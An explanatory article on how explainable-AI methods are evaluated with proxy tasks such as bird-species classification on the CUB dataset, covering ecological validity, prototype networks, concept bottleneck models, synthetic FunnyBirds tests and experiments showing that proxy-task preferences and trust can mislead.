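# Bird classification and other proxy tasks in the design and testing of AI explanations

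## What proxy tasks and ecological validity are

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops and tests explanations of AI systems. An explanation is information for a person about why an AI system produced a particular output or how the system works. Researchers do much of the testing on proxy tasks, which they use in place of the real task. The real task is the activity that the explanation should eventually help with, and it has its own users, goals and consequences. The best-known proxy task is naming the species of a bird in a photograph, often with images from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a public set that covers 200 species.

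A finding that an explanation method helps people identify sparrows does not by itself show that it helps doctors decide on biopsies. In the sparrow task, an online participant might earn two dollars for naming the birds in photographs. An AI system suggests a species for each one and marks the part of the bird that most influenced the suggestion. Accepting a wrong suggestion has no consequences. In the biopsy task, the same method might mark a patient's scan to explain an AI system's estimate that a growth is probably harmless. The doctor has years of training, knows the patient's history and can ask for another scan before deciding. A wrong decision may leave a cancer untreated or put a healthy person through a procedure.

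### What can be a stand-in

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues argue that the task, the data, the users and the measure of success should all come from the intended application. A researcher can replace any one of these and keep the other three, so a study may be realistic in one respect and artificial in another.

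The usual proxy task is forward simulation, in which people predict the AI's output, often with the help of its explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed participants 24 photographs of plates of food, each with its true fat content and an explanation from a simulated AI. Participants predicted whether the AI would decide that fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. In a second experiment, participants saw the same plates with the AI's recommendation and explanation, and gave their own answer about the fat. Forward simulation directs people's attention to the AI and its explanation, whereas people making their own decision can ignore both.

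Data can be a stand-in even when every record is genuine. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues (2021), in which professional fraud analysts checked online purchases. The experimenters had resampled the records so that half were fraudulent, although the actual rate was 15%. An analyst who approved everything would be right 50% of the time on the resampled set and 85% of the time at the actual rate, so explanations have more room to improve accuracy on the resampled set.

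Many studies recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 adults there for their forward-simulation experiment, which took seven minutes on average and paid two dollars. Experts are much harder to find. Amarasinghe and colleagues had three fraud analysts, too few to divide into groups, so they randomised the transactions instead. Whether a participant or task is a proxy depends on the use the researcher has in mind. An ordinary adult is a plausible real user of advice about food, for example, and naming a sparrow is a real task for a birdwatcher.

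Self-reported trust is a common proxy for success. Participants in the food experiments rated their agreement with the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" on a five-point scale. If the aim is better decisions, the direct measure is human-AI team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with AI support. Trust can rise while accuracy falls, for instance when people over-rely on the AI and accept its output when it is wrong. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies of explanations and classified 31 under trust and about 20 under the joint performance of person and AI. Accuracy may be a proxy too. Amarasinghe and colleagues measured lost revenue instead, because a count of errors treats a cheap purchase and an expensive one alike.

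### Four forms of visual explanation

Four forms of explanation are common for systems that classify images. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the regions of the image that most influenced the output. For the sparrow, it might highlight the crown and leave the branch dark. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for producing these maps, recurs in the literature that Rong and colleagues surveyed. An explanation by similar examples shows other images that the system treats as close to the one being classified. In the food experiments, participants saw four more plates beneath the photograph and had to draw their own conclusion from them.

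A concept-based explanation lists named features that a person can check, such as a striped breast or a short bill. A concept bottleneck model first predicts these features and then computes its answer from them alone. A prototype-based explanation places parts of the new image beside matching prototypes, which are parts the model has learned as typical of each class. A prototype network reaches its answer through these comparisons, but a developer can also add similar examples to a system that works differently.

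### Three levels of evaluation

The standard classification of tests comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). At the time, researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application, or declared a class of models interpretable and then optimised within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of testing, which differ in how close the test is to the real task.

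Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the researcher measures whether doctors diagnose it better with the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a partial version of the task if domain experts perform it, because shorter sessions attract more volunteers. They ask for a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task.

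Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified version of the real task. Lay people can take part, which makes the experiment cheaper and larger. Participants might compare pairs of explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, and a prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an output and an explanation, and say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. These tests can measure the quality of an explanation separately from the accuracy of the system, which is useful for general claims about how people understand explanations. The simplified task must still preserve the essence of the application.

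Functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants and instead measures a property that a computer can calculate, such as the number of features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate for kinds of model that human experiments had already validated, and possibly for immature methods or cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Researchers have used it far more widely than that. Rong and colleagues cite an earlier review in which only about 20% of XAI evaluation projects involved human subjects.

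These works use the term "proxy task" differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for the functionally grounded level of evaluation, while Buçinca and colleagues use it for tasks in which people simulate a model's decisions. Both uses fit a broader definition, in which a proxy task is any research task that replaces the one the explanation should help with.

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which features of a real task a simplified one must keep, but they offered hypotheses. The explanation a user needs may depend on whether they have to understand one output or the whole model, what the designers were unable to specify, how much time the user has and how expert they are. Tasks that look unrelated could then need similar explanations. A bedside decision about a patient and a decision about an abusive post on social media both concern a single case and allow little time, while a scientist with a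 large dataset may have days. To test such groupings, they suggested a table showing the measured performance of each explanation method on each real task. They acknowledged that this would be expensive, since each cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

### Ecological validity

Psychologists have argued about artificial tasks for much longer, and most now use the term ecological validity. Egon Brunswik originally used it more narrowly, for how well a cue predicts something a person cannot observe directly. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) illustrates this with a judge deciding on bail. The judge cannot observe whether a defendant will abscond, but can see whether the defendant has a permanent address. The ecological validity of that cue is the correlation, across many defendants, between lacking an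 address and absconding. If the correlation is zero, the cue is useless, and if it is close to one, the cue predicts absconding almost perfectly. Brunswik thought that cues in natural environments are only probable indicators, so even a judge who uses them as well as possible will make mistakes. In this original sense, ecological validity is a property of a cue, so it makes no sense to call an experiment ecologically valid.

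Brunswik used another term, representative design, for the experiments themselves, and developed the idea at length in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). He argued that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people when they want to generalise to a population. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond, a later advocate of his ideas, explains in *Representative Design* (1998) that Brunswik accused the discipline of a "double standard". Researchers studying how well we judge character would recruit up to several hundred judges, show them only one or two people to assess, and draw conclusions about judging people in general.

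Brunswik's own alternative was laborious. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random intervals and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 situations that she, rather than the experimenter, had chosen. According to Dhami and colleagues, the materials of an experiment should match the target environment in their values, their distributions and the correlations between them. The resampled fraud data would not match the target environment in distribution, although the purchases and analysts were real.

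Few researchers have gone this far, for good reasons. Brunswik himself conceded that representative design in full was "a formidable task in practice". Dhami and colleagues add that psychologists rarely draw random samples of people either, and more often take students and assign them at random to conditions. Hammond also reports a more basic objection, that many experimenters do not want to generalise and only want to know what happens under the conditions their hypothesis requires. A forward-simulation study can use that defence if it makes claims only about forward simulation, but not if it goes on to recommend an explanation for use in hospitals.

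According to Hammond, the meaning of ecological validity shifted around the early 1970s, when researchers began to use the term for experiments whose results would supposedly hold outside the laboratory. This confused the validity of cues with representative design, and the confusion persisted. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now defines ecological validity as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments or generalises to them. Its entry accepts that ideas evolve and objects less to departures from Brunswik's meaning than to superficial use, where researchers treat the term as a box to tick for their own work or use it to criticise someone else's.

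Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) go further in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, arguing that ecological validity, as the term is now used, is too vague to be useful. Researchers seldom define it and tend to rely on two loose contrasts, artificial against natural and simple against complex. The first contrast was already in dispute in 1899. Edward Thorndike had studied learning by timing how long cats took to escape from puzzle boxes, and a critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had identified no concrete fault in the situations and had merely called them unnatural. Complexity is just as hard to define. A blurred pattern of stripes may be simple to a vision scientist, who can describe it exactly in mathematical terms, but strange to the participant looking at it.

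Their remedy is to name the context and the variables that matter in it. Instead of "real-world" social attention, researchers would study attention while people bake a cake together or sit in a waiting room. The same approach applies to studies of explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues identified three problems with the earlier fraud study: it had the wrong rate of fraud, it ignored the value of each purchase, and it gave analysts no way to pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague. Researchers can test whether these features change the result. The objection that naming sparrows is nothing like medicine repeats Mills's complaint without identifying any variables to test.

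A usable definition of ecological validity is the degree to which a study's conditions resemble the real setting in the respects that affect the result. An experiment in a bare room with artificial images may therefore have high ecological validity, while one with real hospital scans may have low ecological validity, for example if half of the scans show cancer and the participating doctors normally see it in one patient out of fifty.

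External validity is whether a study's result also holds for other people, tasks and situations. It differs from ecological validity, which describes the study's conditions, although Holleman and colleagues note that some authors use the two terms interchangeably. A trial might reproduce one clinic faithfully, but its result might not hold in another clinic where doctors have half the time per patient. A forward-simulation test might resemble nobody's work and still rank two explanations in the same order as a clinical trial would.

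The two also need different kinds of evidence. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of tests for people with schizophrenia, treats the resemblance between a test's demands and those of everyday life as something people judge rather than measure. Researchers can measure whether a result carries over by running both the proxy task and the real one and comparing the outcomes. Buçinca and colleagues did this with their plates of food, and the proxy task did not predict the results of the decision task.

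## Bird photographs as a laboratory for explanation methods

One misleading proxy task does not mean that the others mislead, and researchers have reasons to prefer convenient tasks. A shared public dataset costs little and lets different groups compare their methods on the same images. Mistakes harm nobody, so researchers can try out methods that are far from ready for a clinic. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) also argue in *This Looks Like That* that people explain difficult classifications by pointing to parts of the image and comparing them with typical examples, as ornithologists do with birds and radiologists do with suspected tumours. If the two kinds of expert do reason alike, a form of explanation that works for bird photographs is a sensible one to try on medical scans.

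### The Caltech-UCSD birds

To build CUB, Wah, Branson and colleagues took the names of 200 species from an online field guide, searched for them on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and had several Mechanical Turk workers check each image (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). The dataset contains 11,788 photographs, about 60 for most species.

Workers also drew a box around each bird and marked the positions of 15 parts, such as the beak, or recorded that a part was not visible. Five workers located the parts in every photograph, and the dataset gives the median position of each part. Workers also described each bird with 312 attributes, each either present or absent. The attributes form 28 groups, most of which concern the colour, pattern or shape of one part. Belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Wah and colleagues took this vocabulary from an online tool for identifying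 birds.

They don't list explaining AI systems among the applications. They wanted to improve the recognition of closely related categories and the detection of parts, and they concentrated on birds so that researchers could study one domain as deeply as others had studied faces and pedestrians. They believed that many of the lessons would carry over to other animals, plants and objects. The task was then very hard. Their own system named the right species for 10.3% of the uncropped photographs, and for 17.3% when they supplied the true positions of the parts, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. By 2020, an ordinary neural network trained for comparison in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) was right about 82% of the time.

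The dataset suited research on explanations in several ways. It is free to download from Caltech. Its classes are fine-grained, meaning that they differ in small details, and Wah and colleagues note that even expert birdwatchers can barely tell some pairs of species apart. Most lay participants therefore cannot name the species themselves and have a reason to consult an explanation, which they would not have if the task were to tell a cat from a lorry.

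All 200 species also share the same basic parts. Two sparrows may differ only in breast stripes or crown colour, so an explanation can show the difference and name it in words anyone understands. A researcher can then compare the explanation with the positions and attributes that the workers recorded. For medical images, specialists would usually have to make similar records.

### Prototype networks

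Chen and colleagues used CUB to develop ProtoPNet, the original prototype network. They objected that heatmaps produced after training do not show how a network reaches its output. Some networks have built-in mechanisms that mark the important parts of an image, but they do not show the user what those parts resemble. ProtoPNet reaches its answer by comparing parts of the image with prototypes, and it can show the user those comparisons.

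A convolutional neural network, a common type of network for processing images, first converts the photograph into a seven-by-seven grid. Each cell corresponds to a patch of the photograph and contains a vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that encode the patch's visual features. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000 across the dataset.

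The network then measures how closely the photograph matches each prototype. It calculates the squared distance d² between the prototype and the vector in each of the 49 cells, and converts this distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is high for a close match and approaches zero as the distance grows. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so a matching head counts equally wherever it appears in the picture. Enlarging the full set of scores to the size of the photograph gives a heatmap of how closely each region matches.

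In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow was compared with prototypes of two birds' heads. Its best match scored 3.954 for the clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 for the Brewer's sparrow. If ε is small enough to ignore, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

Finally, the network adds up the evidence for each species. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With only the two head prototypes, the clay-colored sparrow would get 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447, or about 3.23. The Brewer's sparrow would get 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954, or about −0.53. A function called softmax turns these totals into probabilities, which would be about 98% and 2% if these were the only two species. The real calculation works the same way with 2,000 similarity scores for each species, and each score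 comes from a pair of patches that a person can look at.

Training has three stages. In the first, the developers adjust the convolutional network and the prototypes together but keep the final layer's weights fixed. The loss function penalises wrong answers and includes two further terms. One pulls at least one patch of each training photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and the other pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. A feature that many sparrow species share therefore makes a poor prototype for any one of them.

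After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. The second stage replaces it with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species, so the system can show the user that patch as the prototype. An earlier design used a separate network to draw its prototypes, but that network failed to produce realistic images from natural photographs. In the third stage, the developers adjust only the final weights.

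Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as a comparable network without prototypes. It needs the species name for each training photograph but not CUB's part labels, though Chen and colleagues did use the boxes around the birds to crop the images.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of models in this family, reports that researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its final step is a simple weighted sum, its answer depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two properties, but researchers have to check whether the prototypes are meaningful. Two patches can have similar vectors without looking alike to a person, and nothing in the training requires a prototype to cover a head or a wing. Even a good match doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced it. *This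 Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a method for explaining the prototypes themselves.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues wanted a model that people could correct as well as inspect. Their design has two parts:

y = f(g(x))

In this formula, x is the photograph. The function g predicts concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and f uses those predictions to calculate the species, y. If a user changes a concept, the model can run f again and produce a new answer.

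Koh and colleagues thought this would be particularly useful where people find the concepts easier to identify than the answer. Someone who has never heard of a Savannah sparrow can still see that a bird has stripes on its breast. The table gives an invented example with three concepts and two species, A and B, in which a positive total favours species A. The model has missed the stripes, and the user corrects their value from 0.1 to 1.

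| Concept | Weight in f | Value from g | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped breast | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| White throat | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Orange eyebrow | −3 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | −0.7 | 2.9 |

Before the correction, the total is −0.7, which gives a 33% probability of species A under the usual logistic formula, so the model answers B. After the correction, the total is 2.9, which gives 95%, so the model answers A. The user supplied one fact about the bird and did not need to know either species.

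Koh and colleagues trained f in three ways: on the true concepts, on g's predictions, and jointly with g. Joint training lets g adjust its version of each concept if this helps identify the species. On CUB, the jointly trained model named the wrong species for 19.9% of photographs, compared with 24.0% for the model whose f was trained on true concepts and 17.5% for the ordinary network. But the model trained on true concepts gained more from corrections than the jointly trained one. Koh and colleagues attribute this to its f having learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply.

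Koh and colleagues simulated the corrections, without human participants. A program replaced the predicted concepts with the values in the dataset, one group at a time, so a single correction to wing colour set the values for every possible wing colour. It skipped parts that were not visible. Accuracy improved substantially, but usually only after several groups had been corrected, partly because the program chose the groups at random. They call these results optimistic because the simulated expert never misjudges a concept. A real user would also have to notice which concept was wrong.

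### What the designs inherit from the birds

Both designs depend on evidence visible in the image. A prototype network can match a crown or a wing, but it can't use a decisive fact that appears only in a patient's history. A concept bottleneck model also needs an agreed vocabulary before training begins. Birdwatchers had already developed one, and CUB came with it. In other fields, someone has to choose the concepts and label examples of them, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback of their approach.

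The attribute labels in CUB are unreliable, even with a ready vocabulary. Five workers located the parts in each photograph, but only one worker, who was not a bird expert, described its attributes. Koh and colleagues mention that some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. To remove such inconsistencies, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow received it. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, reducing the total from 312 to 112.

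The labels in this version describe the species rather than the photograph. A sparrow photographed from behind may be labelled "striped breast" although its breast isn't visible. A female may be labelled with the male's colours if most photographs of the species show males. Koh and colleagues recognised both problems but considered the species-level labels mostly accurate for this dataset. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that Koh and colleagues' other dataset, of knee x-rays, has labels for each individual x-ray, so two knees with the same grade of arthritis can have different concept labels.

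Concept accuracy can overrate a model when labels are assigned to a species rather than to each photograph. A network that recognises a species from its head could output the labels it has learned for that species and achieve perfect concept accuracy without using any evidence about the breast, wings or tail.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species labels with the original descriptions of each photograph and found that they agreed for about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rose to only about 84% when they kept just the descriptions that workers had marked as certain. Some workers had described a body or tail when only the head was in the picture. Concept bottleneck models nevertheless reach about 95% accuracy on the species labels, and Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the models must be predicting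 some features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. The 82% figure is not an exact ceiling, because some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes, which the majority vote may have corrected.

They also trained classifiers on the workers' descriptions alone. The best one named the correct species 37.5% of the time, while a standard concept bottleneck model given the photographs reached 72.6% when trained on the species labels. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a photograph shows shades and proportions that a yes-or-no label omits. The rest could come from features unrelated to the named concepts.

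Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which every concept score depended on a single 33-by-33-pixel patch, so they could trace each score to its location and compare it with the part positions in CUB. When they trained this model on species labels, the strongest response for head concepts was near the head in 80% of the cases they scored, but the strongest response for body concepts was near the body in only 18%. The model was using the head to infer concepts for the rest of the bird. When they trained it on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, so the shortcut was weaker, but the model also located head concepts less well.

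This is a problem for corrections. Suppose a user sees no stripes on the breast and sets "striped breast" to zero. If the score depended on the head, f has learned to use the score as evidence about the species in general, and the correction may not have the effect the user intends. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The researchers did test a related design, the concept embedding model, which shows the user one score for each concept but passes a longer internal vector to the species predictor. When they blurred the part that a concept referred to, its score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from zero to one, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for these changes. CUB's detailed annotations had helped to hide this weakness behind high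 accuracy, but they also included the part positions needed to find it.

### Synthetic birds and laboratory control

Natural photographs limit what such an audit can establish. Researchers often test a heatmap by masking the pixels it highlights and measuring how much the network's output changes. But a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change just because the image is strange. Researchers also can't photograph the same bird in the same pose without its beak.

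Koh and colleagues gained more control by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and placing them on new backgrounds, with a particular kind of scene for each species. After training, they swapped the scenes among species. The ordinary network then had an error of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained concept bottleneck model. Because the researchers had changed the backgrounds themselves, they could attribute errors to the backgrounds more confidently than with unaltered photographs.

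*FunnyBirds* (2023) took this further and generated the whole bird. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth designed four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four pairs of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings. These parts can form 2,592 different birds, and the researchers picked 50 at random to be the species. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, varying the viewpoint, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

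Any of the five parts can be removed while the rest of the scene stays the same. Hesse and colleagues also included incomplete birds in the training images, so a bird without a beak was not an unusual input for the network. They compare their approach to laboratory research, in which the experimenter controls every variable and can rule out irrelevant influences. They add that people cannot judge directly whether an explanation correctly describes a complex network. A participant may like a heatmap because it marks the beak, even if the beak had no effect on the output.

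The test of what they call correctness shows how the control works. A program removes one part of the bird at a time and records how far the network's score for the species falls. If the score falls by five points without the beak, three without the wings and one without the tail, an explanation should rank the parts in that order. The researchers calculate the correlation between the explanation's ranking and the ranking by score drop, then rescale it so that 1 means the same order, 0 the reverse order and 0.5 no relationship.

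They also measured completeness, for example by removing every part that the explanation marks as unimportant and checking whether the network still gives the same answer. A third measure, contrastivity, tests whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each. To apply these measures to different forms of explanation, Hesse and colleagues first converted each explanation into importance scores for the five parts. A heatmap's score for the beak, for instance, is the sum of its values inside the beak. They advise caution when comparing forms, because there may be more than one reasonable way to convert an explanation into scores.

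The "ground truth" in these tests is itself an estimate, because removing parts one by one reveals their importance only if each contributes separately. A network might respond to a particular beak only in combination with particular wings, which separate scores could not represent. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation and note that most existing explanations also score each feature separately.

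Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of explanation method and network. Every method was weak on correctness. Many could identify the important parts, but none reliably showed which of them mattered more. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another. BagNet, a network that processes small patches largely independently, had the highest overall score. The researchers suggest that its structure fits the simple form of a heatmap unusually well.

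ProtoPNet did poorly on both correctness and contrastivity. The researchers examined 1,000 patches that it had matched with prototypes, and only 510 touched the same part of the bird as the prototype. In the other cases, the system might have presented a wing as similar to a beak. About 26% of the patches contained none of the five bird parts that the researchers had defined, and 18.5% contained at least four. These results count against the assumption that prototypes represent meaningful parts, at least for this network on these birds.

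Hesse and colleagues concede that their synthetic birds do not fully represent natural images, and they recommend additional tests on real photographs. They also tried realistic backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these and the results hardly changed. This is a better defence of an artificial test than a general appeal to laboratory science, because it checks whether two specific differences from real photographs matter. These experiments do not cover features that the synthetic birds lack, such as a disease with no clear boundary.

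### When a cheap test is enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that an evaluation should match the contribution the researcher claims. Researchers who claim to have improved an application should show success there, while those who propose a general method should test it on a range of synthetic and standard datasets. Results on CUB can therefore support the claim that a prototype network is about as accurate as an ordinary one, but not the claim that prototypes help radiologists.

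Simplified experiments with people suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure, because the experimenter can change the time limit while keeping the difficulty of an abstract task constant. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that whenever such shortcuts are used, the different levels of evaluation must inform each other. In particular, success on a proxy should correspond to success in real use. Until someone checks this, a researcher who optimises for the proxy may improve results on it without making the explanations more useful in practice.

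Saving experts' time is a strong reason to start with the automated test. Amarasinghe and colleagues could not have asked their three fraud analysts to compare 24 combinations of method and network, but a computer can make that comparison and eliminate the methods that misdescribe the network. Experts then need to evaluate only the remaining methods.

Bird photographs are useful for testing explanation methods because controlled tests on them can measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what influenced the model's output. Researchers can remove a bird's beak from a photograph and restore it at will, but they cannot do the same with a tumour in a medical scan. If a method misreports the importance of the beak, they have little reason to trust its account of the tumour. A method may still be faithful on bird photographs and not on scans.

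A faithful explanation may still be unhelpful. A record of every calculation in a network would be perfectly faithful but useless to a doctor. Hesse and colleagues observe that the model already contains its full causal structure, which is too complex for people to understand. A shorter explanation may still repeat what the doctor already knows, or take too long to read during a consultation. It may also be accurate and clear but fail to change a wrong decision. Tests without people would not reveal any of these failures.

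An unfaithful explanation can still be useful for some purposes. If a system marks the stripes that distinguish two sparrows, a beginner can learn to tell the birds apart, whether or not the system used the stripes. But if it did not use them, the same explanation could mislead someone deciding whether to trust the system's answer. A poor test result therefore rules out some uses of a method more firmly than others, and researchers need to know the method's intended use before interpreting the result.

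The bird task also lacks the condition that, according to Doshi-Velez and Kim, creates the need for explanations. They argue that people need explanations when designers cannot specify everything that matters, such as every way a system could be unsafe or unfair. An explanation may then reveal a problem that the designers' measures missed. They consider explanations unnecessary when errors have no significant consequences or when long experience has shown that a system is reliable. Naming the species in a photograph has a clear measure of success, and mistakes have little consequence for most research participants.

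One defense of using bird photographs is that a test task only has to reproduce the mechanism under study. This is a good defense when a study tests whether heatmaps identify influential parts, but a much weaker one when it tests whether people will detect a failure that nobody anticipated, because the bird task contains few such failures.

### Recent work on CUB

CUB has remained in use despite its known faults. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues still describe it as the standard visual benchmark for concept bottleneck models. They recommend that researchers who use it also report how accurately the concept scores alone predict the species, how much the annotations could support, and, where possible, whether the scores depend on the correct parts of the bird. They warn against reading much into differences in accuracy on such uncertain labels.

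*Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) reverses the usual direction of explanation by using CUB to teach a network the reason for a label. Tao and Shokri selected indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, which they describe as visually identical apart from the size of their beaks, and marked the beak in the training images with a small square. Networks trained with these squares learned faster and identified new photographs more accurately than networks trained on species names alone. The birds suit this experiment because one small region is supposed to contain the whole reason for the label, but many real classifications have no such region.

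*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, September 2026) also called CUB one of the most widely used datasets for concept bottleneck models. These works show that CUB is still a normal choice for research on concepts, though they do not measure its share of the whole field.

Bogani and colleagues simplified the bird classification task for an experiment with people. They kept only two of the 200 species, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow, and six of the attributes, so that participants would not have too much to read. They chose birds because most participants do not know the two sparrows but can check fairly objectively whether the chest in a photograph is striped. For contrast, they ran a second study on fraudulent emails, which are more familiar to people but involve concepts that are harder to judge, such as whether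 a message creates time pressure.

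## Evidence that proxy tasks can give the wrong answer

The two food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues allow a direct comparison because participants saw the same plates whether they were predicting the AI's answer or judging the fat content themselves. Two other experiments, on fraudulent purchases, used the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods but differed in seemingly minor design details, and the second team reached a much more pessimistic conclusion.

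### The same plates of food in two tasks

The simulated AI was correct on 75% of the 24 plates, and its six errors always came at the same positions in the sequence. Each participant saw one kind of explanation for 12 plates and another kind for the other 12, with three errors in each half.

One kind of explanation showed the four similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues call these explanations inductive, because participants had to reason from particular cases. The other kind listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. They call these deductive, because participants applied general facts about ingredients to the plate. Participants could spot the AI's mistakes with either kind. For example, one list named avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. In another case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a participant could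 discover by comparing the photograph with the examples.

The researchers analysed the responses of 183 people in the forward-simulation task, after excluding those who failed simple questions such as what colour the sky is. A different group did the decision task. Of the 102 people in that analysis, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

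| Task and measure | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct overall | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: correct when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Predicting the AI: participants who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: participants who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

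Preferences reversed between the tasks, and so did trust. On the five-point scale, participants who predicted the AI's answers rated the examples 3.55 on average and the lists 3.40. Those who made their own decisions rated the examples 3.44 and the lists 3.68. Both differences were small but statistically significant.

Performance did not reverse between the tasks, but the proxy task showed no difference between the explanations, whereas the decision task showed a gap of 15 percentage points when the AI was wrong. Even in the decision task, the gap nearly disappears in overall accuracy. Since the AI was right about three quarters of the plates, the figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 74% with examples and 73% with lists, and the researchers found no significant difference overall. From human-AI team accuracy alone, readers would have concluded that the choice of explanation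 made no difference, but it matters a great deal if the AI's errors are the cases with serious consequences.

### Preference against performance

A designer who chose between the two explanations using only people's preferences in the proxy task would have picked the examples, which turned out to be better for catching errors. Preferences from the decision task would have led the designer to pick the lists, which were worse, even though that task was realistic. The food experiments are therefore at least as strong evidence against asking people what they like as against forward simulation.

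Explanations improved participants' accuracy in the experiments. Participants were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% when they also had explanations, and the last increase was statistically significant. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so participants with explanations did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. Together with the food results, this suggests that a rise in trust may be a sign that an explanation has failed.

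### The role of mental effort

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the different results to how much thinking each task requires. Psychologists have found that people treat thinking as work and avoid it when they can, even in serious matters such as medical diagnosis. People must study the explanation to do forward simulation, but they can skip it in the decision task.

The ingredient lists seem to have demanded more effort. In the proxy task, participants rated the lists' mental demand at an average of 2.94 out of five, compared with 2.79 for the examples, and 61% said the lists took more thinking. People who had to study the explanations would then prefer the easier kind. The researchers suspect that people who were free to skip the explanations accepted the AI's answer when it came with a list, which would explain why they were right only 48% of the time when the AI was wrong. The researchers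 also suggest that the lists may have made the AI look more competent because they took more thought.

Some support comes from a further study in which 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. These answers resemble those from the proxy task, although the participants were making their own decisions. The researchers think that talking about the explanations made people engage with them. If so, asking people to think aloud, a common way to observe users, can make a realistic task more like a proxy task.

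A study of 11 people is too small to settle the matter, and these participants were younger and probably better educated than the online participants. Many of the 11 said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they had examples, which is the opposite of the online result. Some did not notice that the main photograph differed from the other four, or thought it similar enough.

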